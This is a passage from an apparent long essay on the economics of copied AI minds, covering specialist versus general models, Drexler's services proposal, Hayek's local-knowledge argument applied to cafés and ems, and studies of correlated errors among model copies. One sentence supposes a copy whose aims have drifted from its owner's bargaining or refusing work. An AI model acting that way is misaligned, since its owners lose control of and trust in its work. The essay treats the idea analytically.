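The small model more than doubled its score and overtook the unspecialized large one, which uses about eighteen times as many weights for each word. The large model gained much less. Both stayed below GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, which scored 66.0 percent. When Ficek and colleagues retrained the large model on solutions written by GLM-5.2, it improved to 59.4 percent, still below GLM-5.2.

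Specialization thus paid off most where it made a cheap model good enough to replace an expensive one, as when B needs only half a machine and takes over A's coding. Broad general ability doesn't remove this advantage. A firm that needs the same narrow task done a billion times may want a small specialist even if the general model would do the task slightly better each time.

The specialists got their best result with a lot of extra computing. At the 2026 olympiad, a version of the large model scored 535.4 out of 600 in an unofficial run under contest time limits, while the top human scored 498.27. In each of several rounds, the model generated hundreds of solutions, submitted a few, and used the scores to improve the next round. A similar procedure had raised the specialized large model's score on the 2025 problems from 304 to 502. That gain was far larger than the gain from specialized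 training, so the victory over the human contestants isn't much evidence that specialists beat general models.

### Drexler's services and their critics

Hanson's blog post *How Lumpy AI Services?* discusses *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report in which the engineer Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many separate services. Services such as translation, planning and software testing would each have a limited task, and people would combine them to get general intelligence without building one general agent. Learning to do a task would be a separate service from doing it. Drexler thinks this would be safer, because a system with a narrow job has less reason and less opportunity to do harm elsewhere. He points out that software engineers already build large systems from modules with clear boundaries.

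Rohin Shah agreed that services would probably come first, since structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less compute. But Shah thought the history of deep learning favored training one system to do a task end to end, an approach that had already beaten hand-built structures in image recognition and language processing. Shah expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one. Another critic quoted in the post added that unifying the services would be more efficient if many of them need similar abilities.

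Drexler wants people to break a broad goal into narrower ones and check that each is safe. Peter McCluskey, who was only mildly persuaded by Drexler, guessed that in the search for a cancer cure, this checking might add a delay of hours to months compared with using a unified agent. That delay could tempt people to use the unified agent.

Hanson replied with the economics of whether firms make or buy what they need. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its other decisions or is hard to describe in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He thought people had often overestimated how easily huge firms, or huge programs without internal structure, could work. He also pointed out that the best machine-learning systems of the time still had plenty of structure.

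Much of the later evidence on skill supports Shah. o3 learned a replacement for the selection procedure that OpenAI's engineers had designed by hand, and DeepSeek combines its specialists into one model before release. DeepSeek also gives a small example of the point about similar abilities. Chatbots often use a separate small model to decide whether a question needs a web search, and that model has to process the whole conversation again. DeepSeek-V4 instead uses its main model, which has already processed the conversation.

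Structure around a model can still be very useful, as it was at the 2026 olympiad. But the engineers built that structure by having one model write solutions, produce test cases, and write the program that ranked the solutions. Drexler's many services could likewise be copies of one mind, each with different instructions and permissions.

That would keep much of the safety benefit if the limits hold. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues go further and argue that developers should restrict what each agent is able to do. They admit that this gives less general capability per unit of compute, but think the tradeoff is worthwhile because it makes failures easier to contain and behavior easier to check. They also warn that if coordinating the agents requires one with broad abilities and access to everything, the system will again have a single general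 agent, now at a higher level. Their design might not win out in a competitive market, but a regulator or a cautious customer could choose it.

### When separate forks become a market

If Hanson's objection holds, nobody can merge the lawyer em who works at the hospital with the one at the shipping firm. The lineage then contains two lawyers with different skills, but they form a market only if they also have different owners or different aims. A single owner would send each question to the lawyer who can answer it.

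Lawyers who own themselves count as different owners, no matter how alike they think. A copy whose aims had drifted from its owner's might also want something in return for its work, but it could bargain only if it had some power to refuse.

Organizations may choose not to merge what their copies have learned, even when merging is technically easy. Two rival hospitals that rent the same model could cheaply combine everything their copies have learned, but each may prefer to keep its own copy's experience and charge for its use.

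## Local knowledge and who should hold it

The copies at two rival hospitals gain local knowledge about their own patients, suppliers and staff. Economists argued about such knowledge long before anyone could copy a mind, because it affects whether one authority could run a whole economy.

### Hayek's argument

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could get the information, because it exists only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces in many people's heads.

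Hayek granted that a panel of experts might hold all the scientific knowledge an economy needs, but he was more interested in knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper may know only general rules that experts also know, but knows about an opportunity that will soon be gone. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* points out that Hayek never used the term "local knowledge", which his followers adopted later.

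If people reported what they know to the board, their reports would soon be out of date, because circumstances change daily. A board that works from statistics also has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, even when those differences should decide what to do. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot has to make the decision. That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, and prices supply it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to something else, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine.

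Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the data would need something like prices. It couldn't rethink its whole plan after every small change, so it would give each scarce resource a number that reflects its value in other uses. The owner of a million copies of a mind could send them such numbers, and they would economize on a scarce resource such as tin without anyone buying or selling it. But the owner would first have to work out what the numbers should be.

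Ludwig von Mises had also stressed that people under socialism lack incentives to work well. According to Econlib, Hayek went further and argued that planning would fail for lack of information even if everyone had good incentives. Wei Dai's perfectly loyal copies therefore don't solve Hayek's problem, because a copy at headquarters still doesn't know which ship is half empty.

### What a copy still has to learn

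A copy sent to a new place has all the skill of the original but has to learn the circumstances. This adds a term to the earlier formula for the cost of an hour's work. Let *L* be the cost of getting to know one place, and *h* the hours a copy can work there before that knowledge is out of date. The cost per hour becomes

*T*/*H* + *r* + *L*/*h*.

Copying spreads the training cost *T* over all the hours the lineage works, but spreads *L* over only the hours worked in one place. Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour to run and needs 40 hours to learn about the place where it works, so *L* is $80. If what it learns stays true for 2,000 hours, *L* adds 4 cents an hour. If that knowledge goes out of date after 40 hours, *L* adds $2 an hour, which doubles the running cost.

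Copying can also lower *L*. When a human clerk quits, the successor has to learn most of the job again, whereas a replacement copy can start from the old one's saved state. This works even for knowledge that nobody can put into words. A copy of an em who manages a shop has the same feel for which customers will pay their debts. Hayek assumed that such knowledge stays with the person who has it, but copying the person copies the knowledge too.

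Copying a hundred shop managers to headquarters doesn't combine their knowledge. The owner has a hundred minds that each know one shop, and merging them is difficult. A copy at headquarters also stops learning about its shop, so what it knows about temporary conditions there soon loses its value.

The owner may do better to leave the copies where they are and let them decide. Hayek's shipper could watch only a few ports, but a shipping company could put a copy of its best dealer in every port. Cheap copying might therefore increase the number of decisions made locally.

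### Who should own the cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, used a model of ownership to examine whether AI changes Hayek's conclusion. Two managers each run a café, and a headquarters can coordinate them. All three first make investments that no contract can fully specify, such as a manager's effort to learn what the neighborhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds according to what each contributes. A manager who owns the café can expect a larger share, because he or she could carry on without headquarters.

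Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value. It imagines the three parties joining the business one at a time and gives each party its average contribution over all six possible orders. A manager joins last in two of the orders, and joins when only headquarters is present in one. In the other three the manager arrives before headquarters and counts as working alone, because the model doesn't let the managers team up without headquarters. A manager's reward for a little extra effort is therefore

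⅓ × (its value with everyone) + ⅙ × (its value with headquarters only) + ½ × (its value alone).

Suppose the effort adds $100 when a manager and headquarters run only that manager's café. The gain from joint direction, *λ*, multiplies the $100 when headquarters controls both cafés. The manager's autonomy, *α*, is the share of the $100 that the manager could earn alone with the café.

The first term is the same whoever owns the cafés. If headquarters owns them, the second term is $100 × *λ*/6 and the third is zero, because a manager without a café can earn nothing alone. If the managers own them, the second term is $100/6 and the third is $100 × *α*/2. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when

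*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

With *α* at 0.2, *λ* must exceed 1.6. The table shows the part of a manager's reward that depends on ownership.

| Gain from joint direction, *λ* | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $16.67 | $26.67 |
| 1.3 | $21.67 | $26.67 |
| 1.6 | $26.67 | $26.67 |
| 2.0 | $33.33 | $26.67 |

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so above 1.6 all three parties invest more under central ownership. That raises the total surplus, because people who bear the full burden of their effort but get only part of the benefit tend to invest too little. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At 1.3 the managers would invest less under central ownership, but it could still produce a larger total surplus if the extra investment by headquarters were valuable enough.

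All this assumes that headquarters can run a café without its manager. To represent Hayek's view, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume instead that each café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, which the manager can't transfer. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café when only the first manager has joined, so *λ* no longer affects the comparison. The manager's reward under central ownership stays at $16.67, as in the first row, while headquarters has the same incentive under either arrangement. The surplus is therefore higher when the managers own the cafés, however large the gain from joint direction would otherwise be.

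Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes more and more local knowledge transferable. AI can learn experts' habits from records of their work, and Walmart's headquarters can learn from checkout data what only a local shopkeeper once knew. If headquarters can get the knowledge, the 1 + 3*α* condition applies again.

A headquarters that has the knowledge may still be unable to consider it all. In a larger version of the model, with *N* similar managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of their cafés, central ownership is better when

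*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, the threshold is about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés and about 1.2 if it can handle all of them. AI raises *K* because models can take in more text at once, work faster and look things up in large databases. Ten copies of the mind at headquarters, each handling ten cafés, would not do the same, because the gain comes from considering the cafés together and the copies would have to spend time telling each other what they had found.

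Goldfarb points out in a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local owners. In a café franchise, the unspoken knowledge is often headquarters' knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while the manual already spells out much of what happens in the café. A café owner whose AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as headquarters does might not need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect central ownership to prevail where the cafés depend heavily on each other.

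Cheap copying seems to help Goldfarb's side at least as much. If headquarters can rent its planner from an AI company, every café can rent the same one. Headquarters would keep only the advantage of seeing all the cafés' data at once, which matters a lot for a chain with shared deliveries but little for cafés that operate mostly independently.

### Whether firms are already centralizing

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's most direct evidence comes from two retailers that took decisions away from the people on the spot decades before current AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

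They also collect figures showing that large American firms have gained ground:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of retail spending at firms with fewer than 100 employees | more than half (1982) | about a quarter (2017) |
| Share of the four largest retailers | under 15% (1970s) | over 40% (2025) |
| Share of the ten largest firms in total stock market value | about 19% (2010) | about 38% (2025) |

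Other studies they cite connect this growth to information technology. Firms that invest more in it grow larger, more in sales than in number of employees, and heavy spending on software tends to precede gains in market share.

This is weaker evidence for the model than the two retailers are. A large firm can leave most decisions to its branches, and a chain can grow for reasons unrelated to local knowledge, such as cheaper supplies. Nearly all the growth also came before AI could do much of a manager's job. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say the figures are consistent with their theory and warn that past trends may not continue.

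Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions would stay local. People are still good at reading faces and handling unfamiliar objects, and AI does worse in rare situations with little data. They expect these human advantages to shrink. Distance is a more permanent limit. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover has to steer itself, and a trading program or a drone may have only milliseconds to react. Even machines can't write a contract that covers everything, so separate AI agents may need the right to decide what to do when something unexpected happens.

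Law and public preference could also keep decisions local. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, and people may insist on a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think all these exceptions will cover a shrinking share of the economy, though the decline may not be steady, because local decisions are especially valuable in turbulent times.

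### When the managers are copies

The managers in the model hold back effort because they share the benefits. A copy that wants only what its owner wants would count the full benefit, whoever owned the café. It would learn about the neighborhood whenever that was worth the effort, and would never threaten to leave and take its knowledge with it. In the model, there would then be no reason for local ownership, even if nobody could transfer the knowledge.

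Hayek's reason for local decisions would still apply, but one owner could keep all the cafés and let the copy in each decide what to bake. Human firms struggle with this arrangement for the reasons in Williamson's puzzle. Loyal copies would make it much easier, and the owner would get nearly all the gains from specialization without any trade between the cafés.

An em who works for pay has the same incentive problem as a human manager, and copying could make it worse. If the employer may save a copy of the em after it has spent a year learning the neighborhood, the employer could then replace the em with a copy that knows just as much and will accept lower pay. An em who expects this will put less effort into learning, or will refuse to let the employer save it.

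Today's AI models don't bargain over their pay, so the problem affects whoever pays for their work. A franchisee might pay for a rented model to study local customers. If the franchise contract gives headquarters both the café and the model's notes, the franchisee can lose that investment when the contract ends, and so has a reason to spend less. This holds even if headquarters rents the same model, because the dispute is between two owners.

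### Profit and loss as an outside test

Even a firm full of loyal, well-informed copies can pursue the wrong plan. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains why planning inside a firm needs an outside check. A firm judges its own decisions by measures such as the number of daily users. These give fast, detailed feedback but can mislead, since a firm can gain users while losing money on each one. Bankruptcy, the outside check, gives much less information, because it arrives years later and the owners can't tell which of a billion decisions caused it. But doing well on its own measures can't protect a firm from bankruptcy forever.

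Branwen compares this to an experiment in which DeepMind trained 30 AI agents to play capture the flag. Within each match, the agents learned quickly from rewards for events such as taking a flag. But an agent could earn many of these rewards and still play badly for its team, so DeepMind also replaced agents that lost matches with altered copies of better ones. Learning from wins and losses alone would have been extremely slow, but using them to choose which agents to copy corrected for rewards that had led some agents to play badly.

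Branwen argues that markets do this job badly now because firms can't copy themselves. When a successful company opens a new division, it hires different people and often develops a different culture, so its good practices don't spread the way a useful gene does. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects AI firms to overcome this by copying their whole staff. Profitable firms could then multiply and quickly replace failing ones, although each new branch would still have to learn about local conditions.

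Patel sees in Branwen's argument a reason to doubt that one giant firm would absorb the economy, because the firm's internal plans could drift away from what customers want. He also expects shareholders to have more trouble supervising their company, because the AIs running it would know everything about it and the shareholders would know almost nothing. Profit and loss would then be one of the few measures shareholders could use to judge the company.

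The owner of a giant firm could imitate the test by giving more compute to its more profitable divisions, as Patel suggests. This works as long as the divisions buy and sell at prices set by outsiders. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, first published in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025, cites Mises's argument that planners without a real market for steel can't calculate whether steel does more good in railways or in hospitals. A firm that owned every steelworks, railway and hospital would have to make up the price of steel, and its divisions' profits would depend partly on that price.

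So the test requires several owners who can lose money, but not several lineages. Steelworks and railways run by copies of one mind would still produce a price for steel if they had different owners.

### Replies from Hayek's defenders

Several writers have recently defended Hayek against the idea that AI could plan an economy. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, argue that prices come into existence only when people bargain over things they want, so a planner who abolished bargaining would have no prices to put into the computer. Human Progress adds that simulated trading can't replace real bargaining, because simulated traders lose nothing when they are wrong.

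Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* responds to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. It describes a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower but couldn't list the clues. A model could train on recordings of such meetings, but deciding what to record would itself take a banker's judgment. The essay concedes that self-driving cars learned a skill people once thought impossible to teach by rules, but argues that interpreting people is a different kind of skill.

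That distinction may not last. A reader of the essay replied that predictions about what AI will find too hard have often been wrong, and *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) argues that events are already disproving the claim that AI can't show entrepreneurial judgment. Doubts about AI's judgment hardly apply to ems, since an em of the bank manager would have her judgment from the start.

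The essay makes a better argument with the Walkman. Sony launched it in 1979 although its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Customers wanted one only after they had seen it, so existing data couldn't have revealed the demand, and somebody had to take the risk of selling it. Any planner, however intelligent, would face the same problem. It doesn't follow that the risk-taker has to be human, or that competing risk-takers must use different models.

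Most of these replies concern a single planner for the whole economy, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't predict. The reader who distrusted predictions about AI's limits agreed that total central planning is unlikely, but pointed out that a human body is far more centralized than an ant colony, even though nobody plans either one centrally. AI could similarly make the economy much more centralized while leaving markets in place.

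Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* uses Hayek to argue against gathering everyone's knowledge into one central intelligence, though the company accepts that AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics. The company has a commercial interest in this view. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that it released the weights of its model, Inkling, and offers a platform where customers can fine-tune it. If a thousand firms fine-tuned Inkling, they would have a thousand different models, all derived from it.

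### Knowledge that firms keep to themselves

If every firm can rent the same worker, firms will differ mainly in what they own and what they know. Patel's example was Tesla's driving data, which General Motors would still lack if it cloned Tesla's engineers. Needing such private data raises the amount of work at which a firm should retrain its own AI instead of paying a specialist's markup. In the earlier example, retraining cost $3 million and the markup was $2 an hour, so retraining paid off above 1.5 million hours of work. If the firm must also spend $50 million collecting data that the specialist already has, retraining pays off only above 26.5 million hours. Many firms would therefore keep buying from the specialist, even if both sides used copies of the same mind.

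Owners of valuable knowledge often have good reasons not to sell it directly. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026) argues that new knowledge is worth most to those who have it exclusively. It predicts that AI companies will use their models' discoveries themselves or license them to partners, rather than offer the models that made them to everyone. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that licensing and agreements based on intellectual property would become ways to make money from AI in fields such as drug discovery.

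This knowledge may be hard to keep secret. The methods that let headquarters collect a manager's knowledge in a file also make it easier to steal, and a competitor can sometimes train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, as Anthropic accused MiniMax of doing. A file of discoveries or driving records could keep its value for years after a theft. The fleeting knowledge Hayek described is safer, because a rival who steals last month's list of half-empty ships still doesn't know which ones are half empty today. To find out, the rival would need its own copy in the port and the port owner's permission to keep it there.

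## Whether teams of copies lose by thinking alike

Two copies that work in different ports know different things, but they reason in the same way, so they may make the same mistakes when given the same evidence. Hanson raised this worry about copied uploads in 1994. If he was right, a second lineage could be worth hiring even if it were worse at every task, because it would make different mistakes.

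### What a crowd of copies is worth

Suppose *n* copies of a mind each estimate how much oil a field holds, and their owner averages the answers. The estimates are right on average, and each has variance *σ*², its average squared error. The correlation *ρ* between two copies' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*² each, divided by *n*²:

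(*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²)/*n*² = *σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

More copies shrink only the part that is divided by *n*. The other part, *ρσ*², stays however many copies the owner runs. Dividing *σ*² by the whole expression gives the number of independent minds that would do equally well, which is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) and never exceeds 1/*ρ*. With *ρ* at 0.6:

| Copies | Variance of the average | Independent minds that would do as well |
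|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00*σ*² | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80*σ*² | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.64*σ*² | 1.56 |
| 100 | 0.604*σ*² | 1.66 |
| no limit | 0.60*σ*² | 1.67 |

So at this correlation, any number of copies is worth fewer than two independent minds. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) uses the same formula for AI agents in financial markets, where adding agents can't cancel the part of their behavior that pushes in the same direction.

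*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of *ρ* for small AI models. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers was true for each question in a test of common misconceptions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market got 67.6 percent of the questions right, slightly less than one copy working alone, and markets of 5 to 40 copies all did about equally well. Across four model families, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different makers. The choice of questions probably raises both averages, because the same myths appear in the human writing that all the models learned from.

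### Hong and Page's theorem

Lu Hong and Scott Page proved in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that, under certain conditions, a team picked at random from a large pool of problem solvers beats a team of the best performers in that pool.

*The Logic of Diversity* explains the idea with agents who take turns at a problem, each starting where the last one stopped. The theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best solution alone, and that wherever one agent gets stuck, some other kind can find an improvement. It also assumes that a single kind of agent performs best, and that the pool can contain any number of each kind. In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of that one agent, so they all get stuck in the same places. A large random team contains every kind, so someone can always continue.

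The theorem's team of the ablest is therefore a team of clones, which makes the theorem unusually relevant to copied minds. But the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is trivial once its errors are fixed, and that the computer simulation published with it has no real connection to it. The theorem assumes that the best agent sometimes gets stuck and that another agent can always help, which leaves little to prove. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's models and found that the models can't show when diversity beats ability.

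Both assumptions may fail for AI models. Copies of a model give partly random answers, so they don't always get stuck in the same place. And if every developer trains on much the same material, a problem that one developer's models can't solve may also be too hard for the others' models.

### How different other makers' models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from hundreds of models to examine cases where two models got the same multiple-choice question wrong.

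| Data | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if they guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This pattern is harder to explain away than agreement above the rate expected from random guessing, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two strangers would often pick the same one. If the pattern continues, a rival lineage will become less useful as a second opinion as both lineages improve.

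Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting developers or model families may overstate how diverse a mixed system is.

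Models seem to differ more on matters of judgment. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If all the firms used one model's ranking, 75 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random, only about 20 percent got none. If the rankings themselves were random, 0.3 percent would get none.

The best-known evidence on open-ended questions comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked more than 70 models 100 such questions, collected 50 answers from each model to each question, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly called it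 a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed much of this data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original study had compared its similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated questions, which score about 0.11. But two answers to the same question typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Some pairs of models in the original study scored barely higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues still found a real effect, since pairs of answers passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. People have also called time a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how varied their answers would be.

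The kind of task also matters a great deal. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports correlations between the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models over repeated runs. They ranged from −0.45, between Claude and GPT on designing molecules, to +0.50, between Claude and Gemini on planning a route through 100 stops. A buyer can't assume that a rival's model is a good complement without testing it on the work in question.

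### How far a lineage can vary itself

The owner of a single lineage can try to make its copies disagree more, most simply by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation between copies from 0.85 to 0.54 without much effect on accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy also dropped, from 71 to 62 percent.

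Giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or statistician, worked better. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. That is close to the 0.40 between different makers' models, so in this test copies of one model could supply most of the variety that a buyer would get by adding another maker's model. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, also found that roles help. They kept the same small models and varied only the agents' personas. This raised the accuracy of eight agents on school math problems from 90.5 to 93.7 percent when the agents voted and from 75.4 to 85.7 percent when they debated.

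Prompts may change the wording of answers more than the ideas in them. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. By one measure, answers became three times as varied, but the effective number of separate ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a difference that could be due to chance.

Training offers another way to vary copies. Developers usually finish a model with preference training, which teaches it to give answers that people or a scoring model rate highly. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion weights, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. So copies think alike partly because of a late and optional stage of training. An owner could fork the model before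 that stage and train the forks toward different preferences. Skipping the stage altogether would sacrifice accuracy, which rose from 68 to 78 percent in the larger model. Distilling the forks back into one model would probably remove much of the variety.

Copies that start out different can also talk each other into agreement. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had four agents review computer code over several rounds, and gave each agent its own concern, such as security or readability. The reviewers' scores converged. The code had fewer security flaws overall, but certain kinds of flaw became more common because all the reviewers missed them. In a hiring task, one biased agent made the others biased, and they stayed that way after the experimenters removed it. Using models from different families didn't prevent any of this, because the families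 often shared blind spots.

An owner can reduce the problem by keeping the copies apart until each has finished. On the route-planning task in *The Interaction Tax*, agents that refined a solution together produced routes 5 to 7 percent longer than the best of several separate attempts.

### Teams of one model and mixed teams

A mixed team has to make up for including weaker members. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), six open models answered each request and one of the six combined the answers. Using several different models consistently gave better results than using one.

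Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the test and got the opposite result. Their team of six different models won 59.1 percent of comparisons with reference answers, while six answers from the strongest model, combined in the same way, won 65.7 percent. Working alone, the six models won between 25 and 53 percent, so mixing replaced some of the strongest model's answers with much worse ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the earlier study used a weaker model for its single-model team.

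Li and colleagues then ran more than 200 experiments to separate the effects of quality and diversity. Both helped, but quality helped more on all three tests. In one experiment, a small model had already answered each question 30 times. Adding answers from an equally good model raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding answers from a model about 5 points worse lowered it by more than 1.5.

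They also built a test that should have favored mixing, with questions from three fields and a different model best at each. The best mixed teams beat six answers from the strongest all-round model by only 0.17 and 0.35 points. Sending each question to the best model in its field did better still, by about 3 to 4 points. A buyer who does this uses several lineages for their skills, which the owner of one lineage could in principle acquire by retraining.

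Mixing has helped more in some other tests. Yang and colleagues found that two varied agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. A mix of three small models also did better than the average of the three working separately, though beating the average is easier than beating the best of them. *PACE* (2026) reexamined an experiment in which agents debated, with each turn assigned at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. The mixed version beat the better of the two models in three of four debate formats, but the experiment didn't control for how much computing each team used, which can decide the result. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team of agents did no better than one agent with the same amount of computing, and only tied it, at 73.9 percent, with two to three times as much.

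Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did control for cost in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, and they used more recent models. One model planned each task and another carried it out. They tried all 16 pairings of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1 in five fields, and compared each mixed pair with what the same money would buy in same-model teams.

| Field | Result for mixed pairs, in points of accuracy |
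|---|---|
| Software repair | from −36 to +44 |
| General tool use | up to +27.8 |
| Olympiad mathematics | up to +16.7 |
| Medical records | up to +12.4 |
| Financial documents | close to zero |

The 44-point gain came when GPT-5.4 planned and MiniMax-M2.7 did the repairs. When they swapped roles, the pair did 8 points worse than same-model teams. These are the largest gain and the largest loss in 60 comparisons, so they overstate what a typical mixed team would gain or lose.

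These gains depend on which model plans and which executes, which suggests that they come mostly from specialization. Two models with independent errors should be able to check each other in either role. The executor also accounts for most of the cost because it reads everything the tools return, so a cheap model that is good enough at that job saves a lot of money. In the earlier example, B keeps the coding for the same reason, since it needs only half a machine.

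### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, AI agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that a smoothly moving fluid, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents ran on a single advanced model not available to the public.

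OpenAI was still training that model and switched the agents to a later version during the search. By the definition used here, the agents all belonged to one lineage. A separate model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

OpenAI's staff supplied much of the variety through prompts. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, and encouraged groups to try different approaches. About 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and the staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others.

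Copies are well suited to finding proofs because somebody can check the result. Averaging the copies' estimates leaves their shared errors in place, but an owner who can recognize a correct answer needs only one success among thousands of failures. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include one. A second lineage is essential only where the first has practically no chance of succeeding.

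OpenAI didn't try a mixed team, so nobody knows whether one would have been faster. But it did get a hint from outsiders about where to look, because it began the effort after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the Millennium problems. The rumors turned out to concern work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster on a different version of the problem, one without viscosity. OpenAI says it saw none of that work.

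### What a second opinion is worth

Where nobody can check the answer, Begin and colleagues' correlations allow a rough estimate of what a second lineage adds. Suppose A and B are equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same mind and 0.40 between A and B. If a single copy's average squared error is 1, the variance formula gives these results:

| Team | Average squared error |
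|---|---|
| 11 copies of A | 0.71 |
| Any number of copies of A | at least 0.68 |
| 1 copy of A and 1 of B | 0.70 |
| 10 copies of A and 1 of B, with the best weights | 0.61 |
| Any number of copies of both | at least 0.54 |

One copy of A and one of B together do almost as well as unlimited copies of A. For an owner who already runs ten copies of A, adding one copy of B reduces the error more than thirty times as much as adding an eleventh copy of A. This is an exception to the argument for a single lineage, which was based on the assumption that any machine running B would do more good running A.

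B can help even if it is less accurate than A. If the correlation stays at 0.40, adding B to a large team of A's copies helps as long as B's typical error is less than 1.7 times that of a single copy of A and the owner gives B's answer the right weight. Adding a weaker model can easily make a simple vote less accurate, as it did when Li and colleagues added one.

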